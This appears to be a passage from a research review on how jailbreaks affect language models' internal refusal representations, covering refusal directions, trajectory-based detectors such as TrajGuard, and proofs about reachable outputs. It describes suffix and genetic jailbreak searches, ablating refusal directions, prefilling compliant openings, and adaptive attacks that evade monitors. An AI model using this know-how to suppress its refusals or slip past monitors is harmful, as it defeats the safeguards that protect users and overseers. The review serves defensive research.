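| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 72.6 / 45.5 | 74.9 / 46.1 | 37.5 / 28.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.1 | 49.3 / 27.9 | 38.9 / 29.2 | 26.7 / 24.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.4 | 41.7 / 39.4 | 44.7 / 35.1 | 29.3 / 27.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 71.5 | 40.7 / 38.3 | 61.0 / 43.5 | 33.9 / 35.9 |

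For every attack on the Llama models, the prompts that succeeded were on average closer to the harmless centre than those that failed. Gemma did not follow this pattern for model rewriting, and Lin and colleagues point out that it barely separated harmful from harmless prompts to begin with. Some of the averages rest on very few prompts, since the genetic search succeeded only once on Llama-3-8B and model rewriting succeeded six times on each Llama 2 model.

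Lin and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the attacks' searches to favour prompts whose hidden states moved further along the acceptance direction. The success rate of the suffix search rose from 41% to 69% on Llama-2-7B and from 26% to 62% on Llama-2-13B, with smaller gains on Llama-3-8B and Gemma. The genetic search gained little on the Llama models, and its success rate fell from 60% to 46% on Gemma. The researchers attribute these weaker results to the genetic search's dependence on random variation, which makes it hard to steer towards any goal.

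This is some of the best evidence for the geometric account, because the researchers changed only the prompt, not the model's internals. Other work finds a similar shift. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) finds that the model's internal states for attack prompts lie between the harmful and harmless clusters, and *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks weaken the harmfulness signal in most of the models it covers.

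### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for directions by gradient descent, adjusting each direction in small steps to improve a score, instead of averaging hidden states. A good direction had to make the model answer harmful requests when ablated, make it refuse harmless requests when added, and leave its answers to harmless requests unchanged when ablated. The directions they found in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, or better. They also had fewer side effects, with 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

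The researchers then searched for whole sets of such directions. They took $N$ directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another and considered every mixture with no negative weights:

$$\mathcal R_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

Such a set is called a cone. The cone formed by (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, contains every arrow that points up, right or anywhere in between. The researchers trained the cones so that any direction inside would control refusal, then tested 256 random directions from each. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, although more of the sampled directions performed badly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger models supported larger cones.

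A cone is probably not just the neighbourhood of a single true refusal direction, because the directions that define it are at right angles, so at most one of them can lie less than 45 degrees from any given direction. But they might still all act through the same mechanism. Ablating one direction leaves the score along another at right angles to it unchanged at that layer, but later layers can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction weakened the other in later layers.

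They therefore proposed a stricter test, under which two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the hidden states' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that approximately met this condition and still controlled refusal, though each new one was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. This suggests that refusal depends on several mechanisms.

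However, the search's targets were example answers and refusals that the researchers had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every search may have limited how much the resulting mechanisms could differ.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. They may be unable to do what the user asks, or the request may leave out necessary information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B to compute a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete requests and mistaken refusals of harmless requests.

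The directions differed substantially. In Gemma, two directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for categories such as incomplete requests.

Yet steering along almost any of these directions had a similar effect. The researchers built a test set on which each unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Strong steering made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they used. The style of refusal varied with the direction, with some directions producing warnings about safety and others producing statements about being an AI or not understanding the question.

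These figures alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because the effects of different directions can't differ much when a model refuses nearly everything. The researchers report a similar trade-off at weaker settings, where the non-safety directions took effect somewhat more gradually. A clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, where steering had essentially no effect and left refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

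Ablation gave different results. On a pool of harmful prompts that the models normally refused, ablating any single category's direction stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals, while ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81%. For Llama, the figures were at most 39% for a single category and 70% for the mixture. For Qwen, they were 1% to 74% for single categories and 87% for the mixture. Joad and colleagues also say that removing the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled results, in which ablating the same direction stopped only 2% to 14% of refusals, so it remains unclear how much of the models' refusal behavior one direction accounts for.

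If adding any one of ten directions causes refusal, then each is sufficient, but none has to be necessary, because the others can still produce refusal after one is removed. Testing whether a direction is necessary requires removing it. Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions had in common using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set. They found a small core of features that all the categories shared, plus many specialised ones that affected wording and subject matter.

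In a smaller study, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated the style of a refusal from the decision to refuse. They gave Gemma-2-9B requests to reveal its system prompt, which it normally declines by talking about being a language model, and added the direction for harmful content. The model still declined in most cases, but words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions of the same size gave at most 2.16. In a separate experiment, switching off features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of system-prompt requests at 100%. Switching off features linked to system-prompt requests had roughly the opposite effect, although many of the lost refusals became evasive replies instead of real disclosures. The percentages are imprecise because each category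 had only 10 to 20 prompts.

### Curved structure and the effect of training

*SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) finds that removing several related directions suppresses refusal better than removing one. In one model, attacks succeeded 26% of the time with several directions removed, compared with 5% with one. The paper suggests that the states behind refusal form a curved surface, which several nearby directions can approximate better than one. But removing several directions would also work better if refusal were linear and had several dimensions, so the result is consistent with both explanations. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) adds that mistaken refusals of harmless requests spread over more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones.

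Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, found something similar for harmfulness. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for 55 kinds of harm, from weapons to employment scams. In nearly every layer, a single direction captured 95% of the variation among the probes' directions. This may partly reflect the design, since every probe compared its kind of harm with harmless prompts from the same source. When they removed each probe's direction and trained new probes on what was left, the new probes were still highly accurate, so removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove the information. Ablating the main harmfulness direction at five layers also left the model about as safe as before, with 91% safe responses compared with 89%, which fits Belinkov's warning about probes.

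The geometry may also depend on how developers train models to refuse. If most of the refusals in training begin with the same apology, the model may need only a single direction to produce them. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on refusals with varied openings can spread refusal over more directions, which makes refusal harder to defeat by ablating one of them. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to have several refusal directions. So the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found may be typical only of models trained in a certain way.

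### Predictions of the static account

If the hidden state at the end of the prompt determines the outcome, prompts that move the state by the same amount in the same direction should have the same outcome, however different their wording. Moving the state back should also restore refusal, and the state's distance from the boundary between refusing and answering should predict which attacks succeed.

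*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) bears on the prediction about wording. It gave Llama 2 models different personas, worded each in ten ways, and measured the hidden states along the refusal direction. Different wordings of one persona had similar positions, and the personas differed much more from one another. In the 13B model, a persona's average position correlated with how often an attack succeeded (r = 0.963, p = 0.009). But these figures imply only about five personas, and the result covers one attack. The rewordings also kept the same meaning, so the semantic account predicts the same clustering. A test could separate the accounts by using prompts with unrelated meanings that cause the same displacement. The closest so far is Lu and colleagues' comparison of angel and demon roles, which had different outcomes at about the same distance from the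 assistant, but that distance was along a persona direction, not the refusal direction.

Moving a model's internal state back toward refusal can make a jailbreak less likely to succeed. When Shah and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B along the main harmfulness direction in their 2025 study of harmfulness, the success rate of a genetic attack fell from 94% to 50%. But adding a refusal direction makes models refuse almost anything, including a question about yoga. If the same push would also stop a harmless request, then stopping a jailbreak with it is weak evidence of how the jailbreak worked. A fair test would use the smallest push that restores refusal and check that the model still answers harmless requests under it.

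Within each attack on the Llama models, prompts that succeed are on average closer to the harmless centre than prompts that fail, as predicted, but this does not hold between attacks. In Llama-2-7B, rewritten prompts that failed were on average 37.5 from the harmless centre, while suffix prompts that succeeded were 45.5 away. The other two Llama models show the same reversal. It also appears between two versions of the suffix search. When Lin and colleagues pushed prompts towards the harmless centre, those that still failed were 32.6 away, closer than the ordinary suffix prompts that succeeded. A defender could point out that Lin and colleagues counted irrelevant answers as failures, so a prompt could get past refusal and still not count as a jailbreak, which could explain some of the reversals. But distance would then predict refusal at best, and not whether an attacker gets what they asked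 for.

### Does controlling refusal explain jailbreaks?

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) shows that jailbreak prompts reduce the hidden state's alignment with the refusal direction, and concludes that ablating the direction simulates the worst case of a jailbreak. The conclusion doesn't follow. Ablation shows that the direction controls refusal, but not that every successful jailbreak works by suppressing it. A jailbreak might also work because the model doesn't recognize the request as harmful, or because something prevents an active refusal direction from producing a refusal.

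In the earlier example, putting request B inside a story moved its state from (2, 8) to (3, 0), a change of (1, −8). The state dropped by 5.8 along the refusal direction and moved by 5.6 at right angles to it. Ablation produces a slightly larger drop but no sideways movement. If the model answers in both cases, we still don't know whether the story worked because of the drop, the sideways movement or both.

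If all jailbreaks worked by the same movement, a probe trained to recognise success in some attacks should recognise it in others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods on five open models. Their probes read the hidden state at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the attack would succeed. On attack types they had seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time, and over 80% for three of the models. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes transferred better on only one model, a Mistral model with little safety training.

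Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features. The probes may instead have learned to identify the type of attack, which would help them predict success because some attacks succeed far more often than others. Probes that relied on this would fail on a new attack even if all attacks suppressed the same refusal direction. The researchers also used the probes to steer the models, and non-linear probes changed behaviour more reliably than linear ones. So the features these probes found affect the outcome, and a single direction describes them poorly.

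Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether real inputs can affect the other refusal directions they had found. They searched for suffixes that suppressed a direction representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction, and these suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Ablating the direction worked about as often. An attack can therefore suppress refusal through more than one direction, although the search also rewarded suffixes that made the model begin its response compliantly, which may account for some of the success. The model in *Fail-Closed Alignment* was trained to have several refusal directions. Jailbreak prompts weakened individual directions by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed all of them at once.

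To test the inference, researchers would measure how far a particular jailbreak lowers the model's activation along the refusal direction, then impose only that drop on the same request without the jailbreak. If the model then answered about as often as it does under the jailbreak, the drop would be enough to explain the jailbreak's success. They would also need to reproduce the jailbreak's movement in other directions without the drop, to see whether that works too. Fully ablating the refusal direction can't replace this test, because it may remove far more than the jailbreak did.

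Early evidence suggests that the answer will vary by attack. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. In *HARC* (2026), successful role-play and rewriting attacks weakened the refusal signal at the end of the prompt, but it became strong again while the model was writing its answer. The model kept answering, so a strong signal along the refusal direction doesn't always produce a refusal.

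## The case that the path matters, not one internal state

According to the static account, one hidden state determines whether a model refuses. Two findings already described fit poorly with this. Some rewritten prompts fail even though they lie closer to the harmless centre than suffix prompts that succeed, and some models keep writing a harmful answer while the refusal signal is strong. Supporters of the trajectory account think we also need to know how the model reached that state.

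The claim that the path matters could have a weaker or a stronger meaning. The weaker one is that the path contains evidence of a jailbreak that no single state contains, which would make it useful for detection. The stronger one is that the path itself affects the outcome, so two prompts could reach the same state by different paths and get different answers.

The design of transformers settles part of the bold claim. When a model picks its next token, each layer uses only the previous layer's output. If two prompts have identical hidden states for every token at layer 20, they will also match at every later layer, however much they differed at layer 5. So the path across layers can't matter once we know all the states at one layer. But most experiments record only the last token's state, and two prompts can match there while differing at other tokens.

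The history of internal states matters across generated tokens and conversation turns because each new token attends to the states of all the earlier ones. But the text so far determines those states, so any effect of the history is also an effect of the text. This makes it hard to say whether a result supports the trajectory account or the semantic one.

### Paths across layers

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built, is the most developed attempt to use the path across layers. It compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At every layer, it sorts the 1,600 reference prompts by how close their hidden states are to the new prompt's state at the last token. It then records how far down the list the first harmless prompt appears:

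$$r_\ell = \min\{k : \text{the } k\text{-th nearest reference prompt at layer } \ell \text{ is harmless}\}$$

The path is the list of these ranks, $(r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L)$, one for each layer. In practice, the detector averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, which makes the measure less sensitive to outliers.

Suppose the six requests in the earlier table are the whole reference bank and, for simplicity, keep the same states at every layer. At a middle layer, the story version of request B is at (2, 7). Its nearest neighbours are B and C, both harmful, followed by D, which is harmless, so its rank is 3. By a later layer, it has moved to (3, 0), where D is nearest and the rank is 1. A typical harmless prompt would have a low rank throughout.

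Real paths are more complicated than a single move from the malicious group to the harmless one. Zhang and colleagues found that, for prompts from a genetic search, the states were fairly close together in the early layers, leaned towards the malicious group around layers 16 to 20, and drifted towards the harmless group after about layer 22. Some prompts crossed back and forth between the groups. The researchers interpret this as competition between the harmful request and the surrounding text.

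They turned the ranks into a decision with an isolation forest, a standard method for finding unusual data points. It splits the data at random and scores each point by how quickly the splits separate it from the rest. They trained it only on harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

They tested the detector on ten kinds of attack and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna families. Its average AUROC for each model was between 0.923 and 0.953, and it did better than seven other detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. The results at fixed false positive rates are a better guide to how useful the detector would be. The table shows the share of nonsense-suffix attacks caught by this detector and by HiddenDetect, which measures how closely the last token's states align with a refusal direction.

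| False positive rate | Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | HiddenDetect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% | 74% | 52% |
| 2.5% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 93% | 83% |
| 10% | 95% | 88% |

At a cut-off that flags 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, the detector flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as the shop owner's question. This result is slightly less impressive than it looks because a quarter of the harmless reference prompts came from the same collection as those test prompts. The attacks also started from a collection that supplied about a third of the malicious reference prompts, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the results. Reference banks built without that collection performed about as well as banks that drew all their malicious prompts from it.

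Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which an attacker with full access to the model and the detector searches for a suffix that makes the model comply and makes the prompt look harmless to the detector. HiddenDetect caught 4% of these prompts on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. Three other detectors that rely on a single view of the model caught between 0% and 28%. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics caught 76% on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. Against it, 17% of attempts on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. In a wider set of trials on Llama 2, that rate was at most 19%.

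An attacker can improve a suffix efficiently only if small changes to it produce small, measurable changes in the detector's score. Ranks change in whole-number steps, so the researchers attacked a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the harmless references. Some of the detector's robustness may therefore come from the difficulty of the search, and a better substitute might defeat it. When one version of the attack put most of its weight on evasion, the detector caught only 29% of the prompts. That emphasis made the attack less effective, and only 21% of the prompts jailbroke the model. Zhang and colleagues accept that a future attack might keep every layer's state among harmless ones and still get a harmful answer.

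These results are evidence that many layers together are more informative, and harder to fool, than a few. That is a weaker finding than that the path matters, because the isolation forest treats the ranks as separate measurements and ignores their order. It would work just as well if we scrambled the layers in the same way for every prompt. The comparison between layers supports the same conclusion. Using all 32 layers worked best, but the last 16 alone still detected jailbreaks well, and did better than the first 16.

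*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) comes closer to the trajectory account's main idea. It follows how a refusal builds up across layers and tokens using causal tracing, which changes individual hidden states to find out which ones affect the output. A sparse pattern of earlier activity often survived even when a nonsense suffix had suppressed the refusal signal at the end. A detector that reads this pattern improved on existing detectors for several attacks on Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. A monitor that reads only the end of the path will miss an attack that erases the signal there but leaves its earlier stages intact. The finding also makes it harder to argue that the path causes refusal, since the earlier activity was still there and the refusal did not follow.

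### Smooth and turbulent paths

A measure of the path's shape has to take account of the order of the layers. Rahman (2025), in *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, proposed one, borrowing its terms from the physics of fluids. The idea is that harmless prompts move smoothly through the model, while jailbreaks cause turbulence because safety training and instruction following pull in different directions. The speed at each layer is one minus the cosine similarity between consecutive states, and turbulence is how much that speed varies:

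$$v_\ell = 1 - \frac{h_\ell \cdot h_{\ell+1}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}\rVert}, \qquad \text{turbulence} = \mathrm{Var}(v_\ell)$$

The variance covers the middle 80% of the layers. A state that turns by the same amount at every layer has zero turbulence, even if it turns a long way in total.

Average turbulence was 75.4% higher for jailbreak prompts than for harmless ones in Qwen2-1.5B, but 22.0% lower in Gemma-2B. Rahman suggests that refusal in Qwen2 involves a conflict between aims, while refusal in Gemma is automatic. But under the hypothesis, turbulence should have risen, and Rahman offered this explanation after it fell in Gemma. Also, if Gemma was refusing the jailbreak prompts, they weren't successful jailbreaks.

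The experiment also used only ten harmless and ten adversarial prompts for each model. The harmless prompts included short factual questions, such as one about the capital of Bangladesh, while the adversarial prompts included personas and fictional scenarios. The experiment did not control for prompt length or complexity, and it had no group of plain harmful requests. The difference could therefore come from the prompts' length, complexity or harmful subject matter rather than from jailbreaking.

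Complexity alone could plausibly change a path's shape. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured how sharply paths bend in three small models, using 150 short prompts unrelated to jailbreaks. Reasoning and analogy prompts produced average bends of 0.71 to 0.83 radians (roughly 41 to 48 degrees), while simple changes of wording produced 0.27 to 0.31. Bend is a different quantity from Rahman's turbulence, but these results suggest that a path's shape depends on the kind of task. A jailbreak that puts a request inside an elaborate story gives the model a harder text to process, and a harmless story of the same kind might bend the path just as much.

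Pandey and Singh also repeated their measurements with the layers in a random order, with an untrained model of the same design, and with random category labels. The effects disappeared when the layers were shuffled and when the model was untrained, which suggests that they came from something the models had learned. A study of jailbreaks would need the same checks, along with harmless prompts that match the attacks in length and style.

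### The first few tokens of an answer

Simpler, behavioural evidence also suggests that the path across generated tokens matters, because safety training seems to affect mainly how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the same harmful answers to models with and without safety training and found that the models' predictions differed most in the first few tokens. Models without safety training became much safer when the researchers started their replies with a short refusal, and safety-trained models often continued a harmful answer when the researchers wrote its opening. The researchers call this shallow alignment. It would explain why asking a model to begin with a phrase of agreement works as an attack, since the phrase takes the model past the part of the answer that safety training changed most.

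Qi and colleagues then trained a model on examples in which the reply begins harmfully and turns into a refusal. This made the model more resistant to several attacks, including suffix search, so the weakness comes at least partly from how developers train models. *HARC* later found that models keep answering after the refusal signal has returned, which is consistent with these results. By then the model has already begun its answer, and a signal that would have produced a refusal at the start may no longer be enough.

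Shallow alignment is a good example of history affecting an outcome, because the same request can lead to a refusal or an answer depending on the first few words of the reply. But the rule-based account can also explain it. On this account, safety training contained few examples of a model changing course halfway through an answer, so the learned rule didn't cover that situation. The remedy was to add such examples, which is also the remedy that follows from a diagnosis of mismatched generalisation. Neither explaining the result nor fixing the problem requires measuring hidden states.

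### TrajGuard and drift during generation

TrajGuard (Liu et al., 2026) is a defence that checks the model's hidden states for signs of a jailbreak while the model writes. A detector that reads only the prompt would run too early to catch those states drifting towards the harmful region.

The system first needs a description of the two regions. For each model, Liu and colleagues recorded hidden states for 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions and reduced each state to 64 numbers. They then worked out the centre $\mu$ of each group and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the group spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance from a state $z$ to a group is

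$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

This distance accounts for the group's spread. Suppose that along one dimension, harmless states centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and harmful states centre on 7 with a standard deviation of 1. A state at 4 is closer to the harmful centre in ordinary distance. But it is 2 standard deviations from the harmless centre and 3 from the harmful one, so it fits the harmless group better.

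The risk score at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ is the distance to the harmless group minus the distance to the harmful group:

$$r_{\ell,t} = d^{\text{harmless}}_{\ell,t} - d^{\text{harmful}}_{\ell,t}$$

In the example, the state at 4 has a score of 2 − 3 = −1. If it drifts to 6, the distances become 3 and 1, and the score rises to 2.

Single tokens give noisy readings, so TrajGuard smooths them. At each of eight chosen layers, it averages the scores over the last eight tokens after discarding extreme values, and then averages across the layers to get $\bar r_t$. Finally, it combines the result with its own previous score:

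$$p_t = 0.2\,\bar r_t + 0.8\,p_{t-1}, \qquad p_0 = 0$$

The alarm triggers only if $p_t$ stays at or above a threshold for three tokens in a row. If $\bar r_t$ suddenly rose to twice the threshold and stayed there, $p_t$ would cross the threshold at the fourth token and trigger the alarm at the sixth. If the rise lasted only one token, $\bar r_t$ would have to reach nearly eight times the threshold to trigger the alarm.

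An alarm pauses generation while a judge reads the request and the partial answer and classifies them as safe or unsafe. By default, the judge is the same model with different instructions. An unsafe verdict stops the answer. After a safe verdict, the running score returns to zero and the model continues.

The researchers tested the system on 100 harmful requests using 12 kinds of attack. The table shows each model's average attack success rate, including two comparisons with separate safety classifiers.

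| Model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 20% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 21% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 26% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as an average defence rate of 95%. That figure includes attacks that would have failed without any defence, which made up 35% of attempts on average. One persona attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded only 1% of the time without a defence, so TrajGuard had almost nothing to stop there. TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and about 87% on Mistral. These are still strong results, but Qwen3Guard stopped about 88% by the same calculation.

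The comparison with Qwen3Guard is also uneven because the researchers applied Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 only to the prompt, while TrajGuard could use the answer as well. The biggest differences appear where we would expect an answer to reveal more than the prompt. With nested fiction, where the request sits inside several layers of story, attacks succeeded 31% to 35% of the time against Qwen3Guard and 6% to 19% against TrajGuard. This supports the idea that risk becomes clearer during generation, but it doesn't show whether hidden states reveal the risk better than the words of the answer do.

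TrajGuard was less effective against encoded text. These attacks succeeded 29% of the time on average without a defence and 14% with it, so it stopped only about half of them. Much of the problem seems to have been the judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other encoded and nested-fiction attacks, the success rate for encoded text fell to between 4% and 10%. The alarm must have sounded in most of the cases the new judge caught, and the original judge had let those answers through.

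Most of the models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from 2025, attacks succeeded 5% of the time on average with TrajGuard in place. But Liu and colleagues don't report how often the attacks worked on that model without a defence, so we can't tell how much TrajGuard contributed. All the main tests limited answers to a fixed length, for example 128 tokens, which leaves out harm that emerges later. The researchers ran no adaptive attacks, and they acknowledge that an attacker who could see the defence and the model's internals might find a way around it.

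### Whether drift adds anything to meaning

The semantic account would also predict the drift that TrajGuard measures, because the meaning of a harmful answer becomes harmful as the model writes it. Liu and colleagues' own explanation is largely semantic. They argue that attackers can disguise a request, but the answer has to spell out how to do the harmful thing.

The judge's role strengthens this objection. When the researchers removed it and let the geometric alarm stop answers directly, the false-positive rate on Vicuna-7B was 18.4 percentage points above the undefended model's, compared with 1.0 point for the full system. They had set the alarm's threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text to prevent this, but it didn't carry over to a test set in which more than half the questions were harmless but sounded dangerous. The system called the judge 0.47 times per question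 on those, compared with 0.06 times per question on everyday instructions. The alarm apparently responds to dangerous subjects whether or not the answer is harmful, so the judge has to read the text to tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

Another version dropped the geometric alarm and had the judge read the answer every 40 tokens. The false positive rate was unchanged, but this version added 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 for the full system. The alarm therefore made the system faster, but Liu and colleagues don't give attack success rates for this comparison, so we can't tell whether the hidden states revealed any attacks the judge would have missed.

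Some evidence suggests that following the states over time helps. When an alarm needed only one token above the threshold, the false positive rate on Vicuna-7B rose by 8.9 points instead of 1.5, while attack success fell from 5% to 2%. Requiring five tokens cut the rise in false positives to 0.8 points but raised attack success to 10%. But we would see the same pattern if each token were a noisy measurement of one fixed property, such as the subject of the conversation, because combining several noisy measurements gives a better estimate even when the property isn't changing.

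Researchers could separate the two accounts by taking a harmful answer that a model wrote under a jailbreak and showing it to the same model in another setting, such as a request to check the text for policy violations. If the model's internal states drift as far when it reads the answer as when it wrote it, the drift reflects what the text is about. If they drift further during writing, the measurement captures something about the model's own behaviour that is not in the text.

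Another test is whether a geometric monitor's score rises before the answer contains anything a reader could recognise as harmful, which would be a real advantage. TrajGuard typically stopped attacks after 18 to 33 tokens, but took about 86 for nested fiction. Eighty-six tokens is several sentences, enough for a careful reader to notice a problem. To find out whether the hidden states give an earlier warning, researchers would have to run a text classifier on the same answers, one token at a time, and compare when each method flags them.

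### Paths across a conversation

A model's internal state can shift further over a conversation than in response to a single prompt. In their persuasion study, Meincke and colleagues found the largest effect when the model had already answered an easier, related request, and gradual attacks repeat that step several times. Researchers studying these attacks have also found that the model's internal representations of harmful answers move closer to those of harmless ones along certain directions, which bears on whether the model still recognises the harm.

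*N-GLARE* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses such paths to rank whole models by safety without generating any answers, rather than to catch individual jailbreaks. It records the hidden states just before each reply in a conversation and averages them within groups of layers. For single prompts, which have no turns, it builds an artificial path by feeding in the prompt a piece at a time. It then fits a flat subspace to the states from harmless conversations and measures the angle between each step of the path and the direction pointing straight out of that subspace. An angle below 90 degrees means the path is moving away from harmless behaviour.

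The method compares two kinds of conversation by measuring how much their angles overlap at each stage of the path. It uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Lin, Yang and colleagues report that rankings built on these scores closely matched those from ordinary attack testing across more than 40 models and 20 attack strategies, at less than 1% of the cost.

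The design has better comparison groups than Rahman's because it includes plain queries and an idealised refusal alongside harmless and jailbreak conversations. In principle, this could separate the effect of a harmful subject from the effect of a jailbreak. In versions of Qwen3-4B with more safety training, jailbreak paths were further from harmless ones, as expected, but puzzlingly they were also further from the idealised refusal. If safety training worked by steering jailbreaks back onto the path of a refusal, the distance to the refusal should have shrunk. The agreement between rankings shows only that the measure varies with safety across models, not that the shape of a path makes a particular jailbreak succeed.

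Some paths use text embeddings instead of the attacked model's hidden states. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model produces for a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A researcher could embed each message in a conversation, connect the points and look for a gradual approach to a harmful subject. The result would look like a trajectory, with a length, a direction and perhaps a turn.

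A conversation's embedding path is evidence about meaning, even though the method is geometric. It would be the same whichever model was attacked, so it can't explain why one model refuses at the fourth turn and another answers. If embedding paths predicted jailbreaks well, that would support the semantic account most, because it would show that the messages' changing meaning was enough to predict the outcome. To support the geometric account, the attacked model's own hidden states would have to predict something that the embeddings of the same conversation did not.

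### Predictions of the trajectory account

If the order of the states matters, a method that uses the order should do better than one that treats the same states as an unordered collection. Researchers could easily test this by adding order information to Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, an existing detector that ignores it, and checking whether detection improves. They should also compare the full set of layers with the single best layer, chosen on separate data, because otherwise a gain from reading more layers could be mistaken for a gain from following a path.

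The account also predicts that prompts with the same final state can have different outcomes if their paths differ. To test this, researchers could collect prompts whose last-token states nearly match and check whether earlier states help predict which prompts succeed as jailbreaks. If they do, that would count against the simple static account, but it might only mean that the last token's state doesn't fully summarize the prompt, and that the states of other tokens at the same layer would predict success as well as the earlier states do.

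The best-supported prediction is that an attack aimed at one state will leave traces elsewhere. Examples are the surviving refusal pattern in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* and the gap between HiddenDetect and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics under adaptive attack. Both results are about what a monitor can detect, and a monitor can use a trace that has no effect on what the model does.

Kelly's version of the account goes furthest, because it predicts thresholds beyond which a model's behaviour changes. Liu and colleagues describe something similar. They say the model's defences collapse when a path crosses their alarm threshold. But they set that threshold from the scores of harmless text, so it marks the point at which a state becomes unusual. The model may have been certain to answer long before that point, or may still have been able to refuse after it. A real threshold would show up in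 behaviour. To test for one, researchers could stop a jailbroken answer at successive tokens, sample many continuations from each point and record how often the model switches to refusing. If that share fell gradually, there would be no particular moment of collapse. If it dropped sharply, and at the same point on the path for different attacks, the result would support the trajectory account, because the static account does not predict it.

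## Mathematical arguments that aligned models stay open to jailbreaks

Developers keep training models against known jailbreaks, and attackers keep finding new ones. This problem may be temporary, but several groups of researchers have tried to prove that something about language models makes it permanent. Their proofs start from different assumptions about a model's outputs, training or internal states, and how much each proof shows depends mainly on how well its assumptions fit real models.

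### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Control theory studies how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, by choosing its inputs. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat a language model as a system of this kind. The state is the text so far, $x_0$, and the input is a short prompt $u$ that the user places in front of it. They mostly assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, which removes chance. The reachable set for prompts of up to $k$ tokens is then

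$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \text{ makes the model continue } x_0 \text{ with } y \,\}$$

If a harmful answer is in this set, some prompt will produce it. To guarantee that no prompt will, a developer has to show that the answer is outside the set.

The experiments used passages of encyclopaedia text and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b or Llama-7b produce a chosen token next. The search found such a prompt at least 97% of the time for the token that really came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that the model initially rated most likely. In some cases, four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely outputs the most likely. A short prompt can therefore produce an output that was initially very improbable, which is worrying because safety training works largely by making harmful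 answers improbable.

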